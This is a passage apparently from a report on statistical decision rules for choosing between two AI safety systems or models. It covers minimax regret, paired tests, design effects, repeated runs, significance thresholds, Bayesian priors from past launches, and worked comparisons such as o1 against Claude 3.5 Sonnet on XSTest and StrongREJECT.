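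Real models often fail on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's average score. Testing each model on a separate sample would give about twice that variance. For failure rates around 7%, this rule of thumb implies that the two systems would disagree on about 6.5% of requests, close to the example above. A paired test would then need half as many cases per system for the same maximum regret. But Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, and two safeguards built on different principles might fail on quite different requests.

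Pairing also needs an assumption if the guarantee is to cover every possible state. In principle, B could fail on exactly the requests that A handles safely, and a tolerance of 1 point would then require 289 shared cases instead of 145. If the organisation is willing to assume that a request on which one system fails is at least as likely as any other to make the second fail, 145 shared cases are enough.

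The normal approximation becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies this approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The paired example has 500 cases but only 30 disagreements. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 3.4%, while an exact calculation, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, gives 4.9%.

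An organisation needs both systems' results on each case to make these calculations, and published reports may not supply them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Test writers often produce safety prompts by filling in templates or paraphrasing earlier prompts. If a model fails on one member of such a family, it is more likely to fail on the others, so 500 prompts carry less information than 500 independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

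design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Maximum regret rises with the square root of the design effect.

Even a weak correlation is costly. If 500 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the test is worth about 263 independent prompts per system. The maximum regret of the empirical success rule rises from 0.54 to 0.74 points, and a tolerance of 1 point requires 276 prompts per system instead of 145. (These regret and sample-size figures are original calculations.)

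In a paired test, ρ should measure the correlation of the differences between the two systems. If a template raises both systems' failure rates by the same amount, its effect cancels, but if only A fails on a template, every paraphrase of it in the test counts against A.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such grouping on the scores of individual Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if all questions were independent. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Because the ratio varies this much between tests, an organisation has to measure the correlation in its own test.

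Duplicates can also enter when evaluators combine existing question sets. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 38 of its 200 harm questions are near-copies of others. It counts 162 effectively distinct questions and calculates that intervals based on 200 are too narrow by a factor of 1.11. This correction seems too small if the evaluator keeps all 200 questions with equal weight, because the near-copies include families of 12, 9 and 7 questions, and a family of 12 counts twelve times in the average. If near-copies always produced the same result, the 200 questions would be as informative as about 82 independent ones, and the factor would be 1.56 (an original calculation). Deleting the copies would raise the effective number to 162.

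### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same request safely once and unsafely the next time, so evaluators often run each request several times. These runs are not independent cases. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which described 328 prompts with five responses to each, 1,640 in all. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,640 responses would give as much information as about 550 independent ones.

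Repeated runs help by reducing one of two sources of variance. Let V be the variance of the paired difference that comes from which requests the organisation happened to draw, and P the variance that comes from randomness in the models' answers. With K runs of both systems on each of n requests,

σ² = (V + P/K)/n.

More runs per request reduce only the second term. In Miller's example of a single model, with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each question four times instead of once halves the total variance, and further runs can bring the reduction to at most two-thirds. If the same held for the difference between two systems, four runs per request would lower maximum regret by 29%, while running four times as many requests once each would lower it by 50%.

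Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when new requests are expensive, perhaps because experts must write them. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to paired comparisons than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, its standard error was typically more than twice as large, which makes P more than four times V. If a new request costs c and running both systems on it once costs r, the most economical number of runs per request is √(Pc/(Vr)). With P four times V, and a new request nine times as expensive as a run, that is six runs. (The formula is the usual one for two-stage sampling, and the example is an original calculation.)

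Miller warns against reducing this randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, so the test would measure a system the organisation does not intend to deploy.

Trials must be counted differently when human or automated attackers adapt their prompts to earlier replies. Kaur treats a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert's hundred prompts are not independent attempts when each is shaped by the last reply.

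### When testing costs money

A tolerance is one way to decide how much to test. If the organisation can put a price on failures, it can instead weigh the cost of another test case against the regret it would save. Suppose it expects N unsafe requests while the chosen system is in service, each failure costs v, and testing both systems on one more case each costs c. In the worst state, the total cost of testing and choosing wrongly is about

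0.12·N·v/√n + c·n.

This is smallest when n = (0.06·N·v/c)^(2/3). With 100,000 unsafe requests and a failure that costs twice as much as a test case, the best number is about 520 cases per system, close to the running example. If a failure costs ten times as much as a test case, the best number is about 1,530. Because of the exponent, an organisation with eight times as many requests should run only four times as many test cases. (The formula and figures are original calculations for separate samples and any possible pair of rates.)

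The same exponent appears when an organisation can deploy different systems for different kinds of request, such as medical and coding questions. Manski and Tetenov show that, for a fixed total number of test cases, their bound on overall regret is smallest when the number of cases for each kind is proportional to its share of use raised to the power 2/3. A kind of request that is eight times as common as another would get about four times as many cases.

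Testing can be expensive. *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some evaluations of the most capable models now require hundreds of millions of tokens, the units of text that models process. AISI's free tool, optstop, ends a test early once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the evaluator may then be looking for a single rare success.

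*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defines the precision rule as ending testing when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true performance, is narrower than a chosen width. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how well one model performs. An organisation choosing between two systems needs the width of the interval for their difference, which it can roughly convert into regret. In a test of fixed size, a 95% interval 10 points wide corresponds to a maximum regret of about 0.4 points (an original calculation). But a wide interval alone is a poor reason to continue testing, because if B is 20 points ahead, the organisation may already be able to choose safely. However, the formulas for fixed samples do not give the regret of a rule that stops early because one system is far ahead.

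### Tests on live users

Some organisations compare two systems by splitting live traffic between them. The cost of a larger test is then that more users receive the worse system while the test is running. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, study this design for a fixed population of N users. The organisation assigns m of them to the test, half to each system, and gives the other N − m the system that did better. Total regret is

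mΔ/2 + (N − m)·Δ·(probability of choosing the worse system).

The first term is the loss during the test and the second is the expected loss afterwards.

Kawato and Sakaguchi show that minimax regret can help choose m only if both the gap and the noise have limits. If the gap has no upper limit, the first term can be arbitrarily large, so maximum regret is infinite for every test size. If the gap is limited but outcomes can be arbitrarily noisy, the test can be no better than a coin toss, and maximum regret is N/2 times the largest possible gap whatever the value of m.

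With pass/fail outcomes, the gap cannot exceed 100 points and the variance of each outcome cannot exceed 0.25. The test size that minimises maximum regret still depends heavily on the assumed limit for the gap. With 100,000 requests, it is about 1,060 requests if the gap could be as large as 100 points, and about 5,100 if the organisation is sure the gap is no more than 10. These figures are original calculations using the normal approximation. The smaller limit leads to a larger test because exposing users to the worse system can then do less harm.

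Kawato and Sakaguchi therefore ask which test sizes an organisation can reject without such limits. They call a size admissible if no other size does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under the empirical success rule and the normal approximation, the admissible sizes are exactly those up to N/3. Any larger test has more regret than a test of N/3 whenever the two systems differ.

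The limit comes from states with very small gaps, which justify the most testing. In those states, the test improves on a coin toss by an amount proportional to √m, and N − m users benefit. The total benefit is therefore proportional to (N − m)·√m, which is largest when m = N/3. Wider gaps are easier to detect, so the best test is smaller.

A live test thus needs at most one-third of all users, and often far fewer. An organisation that knows roughly how large the gap is relative to the noise can narrow the range of test sizes. In Kawato and Sakaguchi's calculations for 20,000 users, the best test has 2,622 users if the gap is 0.05 times the combined standard deviation of the two outcomes, and 402 if it is 0.20 times. For failure rates of 8% and 6%, the ratio is about 0.055, so the best live test would include somewhat fewer than 2,622 of the 20,000 requests. The one-third limit does not apply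 to a test on stored or specially written prompts, because no user receives the worse system.

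## Significance tests as decision rules, and the case for favouring the incumbent

Doctors and drug regulators usually replace a standard treatment only if a trial finds the new one significantly better. An organisation does the same if it keeps A unless B's lead is significant at the 5% level. It then needs about 25 times as many cases to meet the same tolerance as it would under the empirical success rule. Defending the 5% rule therefore requires a reason for favouring the incumbent that the regret calculations have so far left out.

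### Manski's objections

Medical researchers conventionally limit the probability of a mistaken switch to 5%, and choose a sample size that leaves a 10 to 20% probability of a mistaken refusal. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, finds nothing in the theory of testing to explain why a clinician should tolerate mistaken refusals so much more readily than mistaken switches. He also objects that the error rates don't reflect how much patients would lose from a mistake.

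Manski illustrates both objections with an invented cancer treatment. Patients live for one year on average with the standard treatment. With the new one they live on average for either four months or five years, and nobody knows which. Patients lose two-thirds of a year on average if doctors wrongly switch to the new treatment, and four years if doctors wrongly keep the standard one. The table gives the regret, in years of life, for three tests that doctors could apply to the same trial. The first two rows are Manski's, and the third is an original calculation using the normal approximation.

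| Chance of a mistaken switch / refusal | Regret if the new treatment is worse | Regret if it is better | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 20% (conventional) | 1/30 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 20% / 5% (reversed) | 2/15 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 23% / 4% (smallest maximum) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Manski's example favours the new treatment because patients could gain far more from it than they could lose. Suppose instead that patients live for five years with the standard treatment, and for either one year or five years and eight months with the new one. The conventional test then has a maximum regret of 1/5 of a year and the reversed test 4/5 (an original calculation). So Manski's example is a reason not to fix the error rates before asking how bad each error would be. A strict test can still be justified when a bad replacement could do much more harm than a good one could prevent.

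### A trial of COVID-19 drugs

Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, examined an early trial of the antiviral drugs lopinavir and ritonavir. Of 99 patients with severe COVID-19 who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. The estimated benefits were not statistically significant, so the investigators concluded that the drugs had shown "no benefit", and US treatment guidelines later described the findings as negative.

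The interval included zero, but it also included a 17-point fall in mortality. Manski points out that zero has no special status among the values inside an interval. A doctor who had to treat patients at the time might reasonably have read the trial as weak evidence for the drugs.

For a trial with 100 patients in each group, Manski and Tetenov calculated a maximum regret of 7.1 points for doctors who rely on the test and 1.2 points for doctors who use the empirical success rule. (The ratio is about six rather than the five given earlier because the test was two-sided, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of adopting a drug with no effect.) Doctors who rely on the test would need about 4,000 patients per group to do as well as doctors who use the empirical success rule do with 100.

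If the drugs cut mortality from 25% to 20%, doctors using the test would reject them after 87% of trials, while doctors using the empirical success rule would reject them after 21%. If the drugs raised mortality from 25% to 30%, doctors using the test would adopt them after 0.3% of trials.

Later in 2020 the much larger Recovery trial in Britain found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. If that is right, neither rule would have caused extra deaths, but doctors using the empirical success rule would have given patients a useless treatment with side effects. Manski and Tetenov defend treating the two options equally only when the researchers have chosen the treatments carefully, have no financial conflict of interest, and report every outcome that matters to patients. They also accept that one might reasonably favour standard care that is known to work well. Some of these conditions may not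 hold for an organisation choosing between AI systems.

### The weight implied by a 5% rule

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, offers a way to favour the incumbent openly. He separates Type I regret, the expected loss from mistakenly switching, from Type II regret, the expected loss from mistakenly refusing to switch. The decision maker gives Type I regret a weight K and chooses the rule that minimises

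max{K × largest Type I regret, largest Type II regret}.

With K = 1 this is ordinary minimax regret.

Suppose that B's observed lead is normally distributed with standard error σ, and that the organisation deploys B if the lead exceeds t standard errors. If the true gap is h standard errors, then

Type I regret = σ·h·Φ(−h − t) when A is better,

Type II regret = σ·h·Φ(t − h) when B is better.

A higher threshold reduces Type I regret and increases Type II regret. The best threshold for a given K is therefore the one at which K times the largest Type I regret equals the largest Type II regret.

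The same calculation can start from a threshold and find the weight that would justify it. A one-sided 5% test has t = 1.645. Type I regret then peaks at 0.0082σ, when A is better by about 0.4 standard errors, and Type II regret peaks at 0.837σ, when B is better by about 1.5 standard errors. The 5% rule is the best choice only if the weight K is 0.837/0.0082, or about 102. Opocher reports the same figure, and a weight of about 970 for a 1% test. The other rows in the table and the leads in the last column are original calculations.

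| Weight K on a mistaken switch | Threshold (standard errors) | One-sided significance level | Lead B needs in the running example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | any |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 27% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.24 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 102 | 1.645 | 5% | 2.65 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | 3.75 |

B's observed lead is 2 points, so the organisation should deploy B unless it gives an unsafe reply caused by switching more than about 30 times the weight of one caused by staying. The person harmed by the reply has no reason to make that distinction. The need for caution about safety doesn't justify such a large weight either, since mistakenly keeping A also leaves the less safe system in service. The justification has to be some cost or danger that the failure counts do not include.

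A minimax-regret rule sometimes rejects a new option that a significance test would adopt. Lim and Park applied such a rule to an experiment on giving people information. In 18 subgroups, the rule led to withholding the information although a test at the 5% or 10% level supported providing it. This happened because the vote-counting rule handles unequal samples poorly, as described earlier. In one subgroup, the success rates were 8 out of 34 with the information and 2 out of 20 without it, but the rule compares successes minus failures, which were −18 with the information and −16 without it.

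### Switching costs and worthless candidates

When an organisation replaces a system, engineers have to recheck everything that depends on it, and users have to get used to different behaviour. Suppose the organisation would accept a failure rate up to c points higher to avoid this work. B is then worth deploying only if it is better by more than c points, and the obvious change to the empirical success rule is to deploy B when its observed lead exceeds c. In the running example, the organisation would switch if c were less than 2 points.

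A significance threshold is a poor substitute for c because the threshold depends on the size of the test. To reach significance, B needs a lead of about 2.65 points with 500 cases per system and about 0.84 points with 5,000, although the work of replacing A is the same.

A more serious difficulty arises when an organisation tests many candidates and most of them make no difference. Adopting a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent causes no regret, so regret alone gives no reason to avoid it. But an organisation using the empirical success rule would adopt about half of these candidates. If it tested one such candidate a month, it would make about six pointless replacements a year, compared with roughly one every 20 months under the 5% rule.

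Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's platform for comparing product versions on live users, simulated this situation in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026). In their simulations, 70% of candidates have no effect, and the others help or harm by an average of about 0.16 standard deviations of the outcome. Regret is the size of the effect when the choice is wrong, plus a fixed penalty each time the organisation ships a new version.

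One of their rules ends the test once the expected loss from choosing the leading version is small enough, and ships the new version if it is ahead. It has the lowest regret when shipping is free, but it ships about half of all candidates. Another rule requires the data to be more than twice as probable with a real effect as with none, and it ships about 18%. This stricter rule does better once the cost of shipping exceeds about 2% of the average real effect. At higher costs, rules with a conventional 5% error rate do better still.

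That crossover is surprisingly low. If real differences between AI systems averaged 2 points, it would correspond to a switching cost of only 0.04 points, or 40 failures in 100,000 requests. But the rule that ships the leading version ignores this cost even though it is known, so the simulations partly measure the resulting loss.

An organisation that knew the mix of candidates could use it as a prior and work out the best threshold directly. With 1,000 users per version and a shipping cost of 2% of the average effect, it should ship if the lead exceeds about 0.7 standard errors. The 5% threshold would be best if the shipping cost were about 11% of the average effect. (These thresholds are original calculations for a test of fixed size.) Switching costs and weak candidates can justify a demanding rule, but an organisation has to estimate both to know how demanding the rule should be.

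### Harms outside the test

After a year in service, an incumbent's faults have had time to show. A candidate might refuse harmless requests, disclose private data or mishandle a tool in ways that a test of unsafe requests would never detect. To address this, Manski proposes measuring such side effects and combining them with the main outcome. His example is warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. In trials of the drug, researchers have treated stroke as the primary outcome and bleeding as a secondary one.

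Some harms will still go unmeasured. Suppose the organisation believes that B's untested harms could be as small as A's, or worse by an amount equivalent to up to u points of failure rate. If the test were large enough to reveal the gap in tested failures, Δ, almost exactly, the largest regret from deploying B would be u − Δ and the largest regret from keeping A would be Δ. The organisation should then deploy B if Δ is more than u/2. If B's untested harms could equally well be better or worse than A's by up to u, the two largest regrets would be equal at a gap of zero, and there would be no case for favouring A. (This is an original calculation, and it assumes that the organisation must make a definite choice.)

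The case for favouring the incumbent therefore needs evidence that unpleasant surprises are more likely with the new system, not just uncertainty. Such evidence may well exist if B has new abilities or access to new tools, but not if B differs from A only in a small correction.

A weight of 100 is easiest to defend if B could have a severe hidden fault and the organisation could not undo the switch, as when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. It is harder to defend for a hosted system that engineers can roll back within an hour. Even in the first situation, a significance test is an odd form of protection, because running more test cases of the same kind lowers the lead B needs but does not make a hidden fault less likely.

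### Developers who supply their own evidence

Tetenov found it hard to justify the unequal treatment of errors as a single decision maker's choice. His justification for significance tests instead starts from a conflict of interest. In Tetenov (2012), *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, the developers of a new product gain from its approval even if it is harmful, know more about its quality than the regulator does, and must pay for the trial in advance.

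In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) derives the significance level a regulator should use. Suppose a trial costs the developer c and approval is worth b. A developer whose product is no better than the existing one passes a test at level α with probability at most α, so its expected profit is at most αb − c, which is zero or negative if α is no higher than c/b. A regulator who commits to the level c/b can therefore deter developers who know their products are no better. Developers with much better products are likely to pass, so they still have a reason to apply.

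Tetenov puts this ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III drug trial, the last and largest stage of testing before approval. This implies that regulators should be less strict than convention requires. In the asymmetric regret calculation, a 15% level corresponds to a weight of about 17 (an original calculation).

Safety tests of AI systems can be much cheaper relative to what the developer stands to gain. If a developer pays $50,000 for a test and hopes to win a contract worth $5 million, the formula gives a significance level of 1%. For a $5,000 test it gives 0.1%, far stricter than the usual 5%. But if the organisation pays for the test, a developer loses nothing by submitting a worthless system, so no significance level will deter the developer from doing so.

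The argument also depends on what the developer has to disclose. Suppose the developer privately tests 20 variants, none of them better than the incumbent, and submits only the best result. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes at the 5% level is up to 64%. A stricter level would reduce that chance, but the organisation would do better to run its own test on cases the developer has never seen.

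Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because one party must rely on another whose interests differ. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, extends the analysis to researchers who test several hypotheses at once. The right correction depends on how costs grow with the number of hypotheses. In the model above, a developer who submits J worthless candidates for a single fixed cost c expects a profit of at most Jαb − c, so the regulator has to lower the significance level to c/(Jb). If every candidate costs c to test, the level can stay at c/b. AI developers can often run another variant through an existing test at very little cost, so they are closer to the first case, which requires dividing the level by J.

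### Keep the incumbent or test again?

Instead of choosing between the two systems now, the organisation could postpone the choice and collect more data. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use this third option to reinterpret significance tests. Under their minimax-regret rule, a decision maker adopts a new policy if the evidence for it is strong enough, keeps the existing one if the evidence against the new policy is strong enough, and runs a second study if the result is in between. The thresholds depend on the cost and precision of the second study. If more data would be too expensive, the range in between disappears and the decision maker uses the empirical success rule.

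They also define the A-value, the highest cost at which a second study is still worthwhile given the results of the first. For the running example and a second test of the same size, it is about 0.011 standard errors, or 0.017 points of failure rate (an original calculation). Over 100,000 unsafe requests, that amounts to about 17 failures. The organisation should test again if one failure costs it more than running both systems on about 30 more cases. Otherwise it should deploy B immediately. Under the 5% rule the organisation settles on A despite B's 2-point lead, which this approach would never recommend.

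Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out the benefits lost while the decision maker waits. This omission matters little if a second test takes a day and the chosen system will be in service for months. It matters more if A has a fault that attackers are already exploiting.

### When the candidate is the safer system

Organisations often build a candidate because the incumbent is unsafe. If B is a new version of a filter that closes a known gap in A, a rule that favours the incumbent keeps the filter with the gap when the test data are inconclusive. Manski and Tetenov made a similar point about COVID-19, for which standard care had developed in an emergency and had not been through clinical trials.

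Under the 5% rule, which protects A, if A fails on 40 of 500 requests, the organisation deploys B only if B fails on 26 or fewer. If the organisation gave B the same protection, and deployed it unless A was significantly safer, B could fail on up to 55. For any result from 27 to 55 failures, the choice depends entirely on which system the organisation protects. Non-inferiority tests, which a later section covers, reduce this effect but still treat the two systems differently.

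Once B replaces A, the protection also passes to B. If the switch was a mistake, A has to show a significant lead before the organisation will bring it back. A team that releases a new version every few weeks would repeatedly change which system it protects, without learning anything new about the older versions.

### Pairing and two published comparisons

The previous section showed that pairing can change the result of a significance test even when the totals stay the same. The result also depends on how many requests both systems fail on. If both fail on 22 of the 500 requests in the running example, A alone fails on 18 and B alone on 8. The exact one-sided p-value is then about 0.04, so the organisation deploys B under the 5% rule.

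If both systems fail on only 18 requests, A alone fails on 22 and B alone on 12. The p-value is then 0.06, so the organisation keeps A. (These p-values are this report's own calculations.) The 5% rule therefore requires the results for each request, whereas the empirical success rule requires only the totals.

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) provides real counts for comparing the two rules. It re-examines an OpenAI paper that compared two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date. The first test, XSTest, has 250 prompts, including harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a model succeeds by answering them. The second, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests, and a model succeeds by refusing. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring a chart in the OpenAI paper.

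Suppose an organisation uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is considering o1. The weights in the last column are original calculations using the normal approximation.

| Test | o1 successes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet successes | One-sided p-value | Choice under the 5% rule | Weight K above which to keep Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.06 | Sonnet | about 76 |
| StrongREJECT | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.002 | o1 | about 8,000 |

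Under the empirical success rule, the organisation would choose o1 on either test. Under the 5% rule, it would choose o1 on StrongREJECT but not on XSTest, and if it required a significant lead on both tests it would keep Sonnet. This is a strange reason to keep Sonnet, since o1 did better at refusing harmful requests and also at answering harmless ones. (Beyer and colleagues report two-sided p-values, which are twice as large. They also accept the OpenAI paper's overall conclusion, because it rests on larger internal tests as well.)

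These p-values are calculated as if the models had faced separate samples, but both answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed 18 times and Sonnet 28 times, and the totals don't show how many of those failures were on the same prompts. If none were, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.09. If Sonnet also failed all 18 prompts that o1 failed, the p-value would be 0.001. Eight shared failures would be enough to make o1's lead significant (original calculations).

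The StrongREJECT result turned out to be the weaker of the two once people checked the automated judge's scores. The corrected success rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Sonnet, and the one-sided p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.19. The judge had underestimated Sonnet's success rate by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5. With the corrected scores, an organisation would keep Sonnet if the weight it put on a mistaken switch were above about 10, instead of 8,000 (this report's calculation). The 5% rule did not protect the organisation against the judge's errors, because a p-value allows only for chance in the sampling of cases and assumes that every reply was scored correctly.

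## Bayesian, worst-outcome and risk-averse alternatives to minimax regret

An organisation that gives up the 5% rule does not have to adopt minimax regret in its place. It could weigh the states with prior probabilities, guard against the worst outcome, or accept slightly worse average results to make a very bad one less likely. Each alternative disputes part of the case for minimax regret, which has four premises:

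1. The organisation has no prior over the states that it finds credible.
2. It can measure losses on one scale, so that a point of failure rate counts the same in every state.
3. It can judge a rule by its average result over the samples the test might produce.
4. It should compare rules by the state in which that average is worst.

An organisation that accepts all four, and measures its loss against the better system in each state, will choose by minimax regret.

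### Losses on one scale and the weight on the worst state

Regret treats a fall in the failure rate from 3% to 1% as equal to a fall from 51% to 49%. This is right if every failure does the same harm, because either change prevents 2,000 failures in 100,000 unsafe requests. An organisation that considers the first fall a greater achievement can convert failure rates to another scale before it calculates regret. If the numbers of cases are equal and the new scale has an upper limit, the empirical success rule still has the smallest maximum regret, so the organisation's choice would stay the same. This is because the mirror-image argument relies only on a higher failure rate being worse. A scale of ratios, where going from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as going from 10% to 1%, has no upper limit, so maximum regret is infinite under every rule.

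The weight that minimax regret puts on the worst state is harder to defend, since the organisation may think that state very unlikely. For two equally tested systems, this weight affects the sample size but not the choice of rule, because the empirical success rule is also best under any prior that treats the systems alike. For a tolerance of 1 point, an organisation needs 145 cases per system if any pair of rates is possible, but only about 40 if it is sure that both rates are below 10% (an original calculation using the normal approximation).

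The worst state on a list may also be less bad than the worst that could happen. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has thought to list. He also accepts that when neither option is better in every state, one can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

### Bayesian choice

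A Bayesian updates a prior with the test result and deploys the system with the lower expected failure rate. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a certain set of axioms behaves as if they had a prior and maximised expected utility. Manski argues that this prior is a mathematical construct, derived from a pattern of hypothetical choices, and need not correspond to anything real. An organisation also cannot use the theorem to choose a prior for a model it has barely tested.

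If the two systems are equally tested, the organisation may not need to specify an exact prior. A prior is symmetric if it gives every state the same probability as its mirror image, in which A and B exchange failure rates. The empirical success rule is the best response to every pair of equally likely mirror-image states, so it is also the Bayesian choice under any symmetric prior.

In the running example, a Bayesian who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate failure rates of 8.2% (41/502) for A and 6.2% (31/502) for B. Someone who expected both rates to be near 5% would get different estimates but make the same choice.

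The empirical success rule and the Bayesian approach can disagree when the two systems are tested on different numbers of cases. In the earlier example, B passed its only case and A passed 19 out of 20, so the empirical success rule favours B. A Bayesian who started by treating all success rates as equally likely would estimate rates of 67% for B and 91% for A, and so would keep A.

### Priors from past launches

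The prior need not be symmetric, and an organisation that has tested many candidates can estimate one from its records. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, work out what follows for Netflix, which tests changes to its product on live users. Suppose the true advantages of past candidates are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a test measures a new candidate's advantage with standard error s. The expected advantage, given the test result, is positive if

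observed lead > −μ·s²/τ².

If past candidates were on average as good as the incumbent, μ is zero and the organisation should deploy any candidate that is ahead. If they were worse on average, μ is negative and a new candidate needs a larger lead, especially in a small test.

The table applies this formula to tests of the running example's size, with τ equal to 1 point. The last three columns give the average reduction in the failure rate, in points, for each candidate tested. (All the figures are original calculations.)

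| Average past candidate | Share that were safer | Lead needed (points) | Empirical success | 5% rule | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as the incumbent | 50% | any | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 points less safe | 31% | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 point less safe | 16% | 2.6 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If past candidates were half a point less safe on average, mistaken switches cancel nearly all the benefit of the empirical success rule, and even the 5% rule does better. B's 2-point lead would still justify deploying B, but the organisation should expect a true improvement of only about 0.2 points. If past candidates were one point less safe on average, the organisation should keep A.

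In the last row the 5% rule is almost exactly right, so an organisation with 500 cases per system could defend the rule by showing that only about one candidate in six is an improvement. With 5,000 cases per system, the organisation would have to show that fewer than one candidate in a thousand is an improvement (an original calculation, again with τ equal to 1 point).

Evidence from Netflix does not support such pessimism there. Sudijono and colleagues report that the effects of product changes usually centre near zero. For one group of Netflix experiments, the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, using a conventional threshold could lose nearly 80% of the attainable gain. The 5% threshold would have been best if adopting a change cost about nine times the size of the average past effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers,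 or if losses mattered about 60 times as much as equal gains.

An AI developer cannot simply borrow these results, because Netflix was measuring benefits to its business, and new model versions built mainly for greater ability might be less safe on average. The developer needs its own record of past candidates, and a short record gives only a rough estimate of their average. With the spread in the table and 20 past candidates, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.4 points (an original calculation). The developer could then hardly tell the first row from the second, although the lead B needs rises from zero to 1.3 points between them. For new programmes without enough past data, Sudijono and colleagues recommend the minimax-regret rule, which again means deploying whichever system is ahead. They suggest the same rule, or a conventional test, for a candidate unlike its predecessors.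 The premise that no credible prior exists is therefore more plausible for a new kind of model than for the fortieth revision of a filter.

### Scoring decision rules on past experiments

An organisation with many past experiments could also compare decision rules directly, by estimating how much it would have gained from using each rule throughout. Adding up the measured gains of the options each rule would have selected exaggerates the total. A rule tends to select options that were lucky in the test, so their measured gains are on average larger than their true gains. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and adding more experiments of the same size does not remove it.

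Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid the problem by selecting an option with one part of the data and measuring it with another. They divide the users in each experiment into several groups, apply the decision rule to all but one group, and measure the selected option's result in the remaining group. They repeat this with each group left out in turn and average the results. The estimate is usually a little too low because the rule has less data than it would in practice, but using more groups reduces this bias.

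The method was applied to 123 past Netflix experiments to compare three rules. Netflix's existing rule launched the option with the largest statistically significant gain on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the long-term goal. One alternative used a new proxy. The other launched the option with the largest gain on the new proxy if its gain on either proxy was significant. The simple calculation put this last rule far ahead of the other alternative, but the corrected calculation put them about level. Both alternatives did better than the existing rule. Netflix adopted the last rule, which had an estimated improvement of 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

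All three rules required statistical significance, so the study does not show whether the empirical success rule or a prior from past launches would have done better. It also describes a company acting on a result that was not significant at the 5% level. Chou and colleagues argued as a decision theorist would, justifying the change by its large potential gain and modest cost.

An AI developer could use the same method if it had kept the result for every request in its past comparisons. It would use half the requests to choose between two versions and the other half to measure the difference between them. With a dozen past releases, the answer would be very noisy. The method also assumes that the gain from launching one version does not depend on which others were launched.

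### Maximin and ignoring the data

Maximin also uses the worst state, but it measures the outcome itself instead of regret. For failure rates, the organisation chooses the rule whose highest expected failure rate is lowest. Suppose it knows that A fails on 8% of requests, tests B on 500, and considers any failure rate possible for B. (The figures are original calculations.)

| Rule | Expected failure rate if B's is 4% | If B's is 9% | Worst case | Maximum regret (points) |
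|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep A | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8 |
| Empirical success | 4.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0.2 |
| Always deploy B | 4.0% | 9.0% | 100% | 92 |

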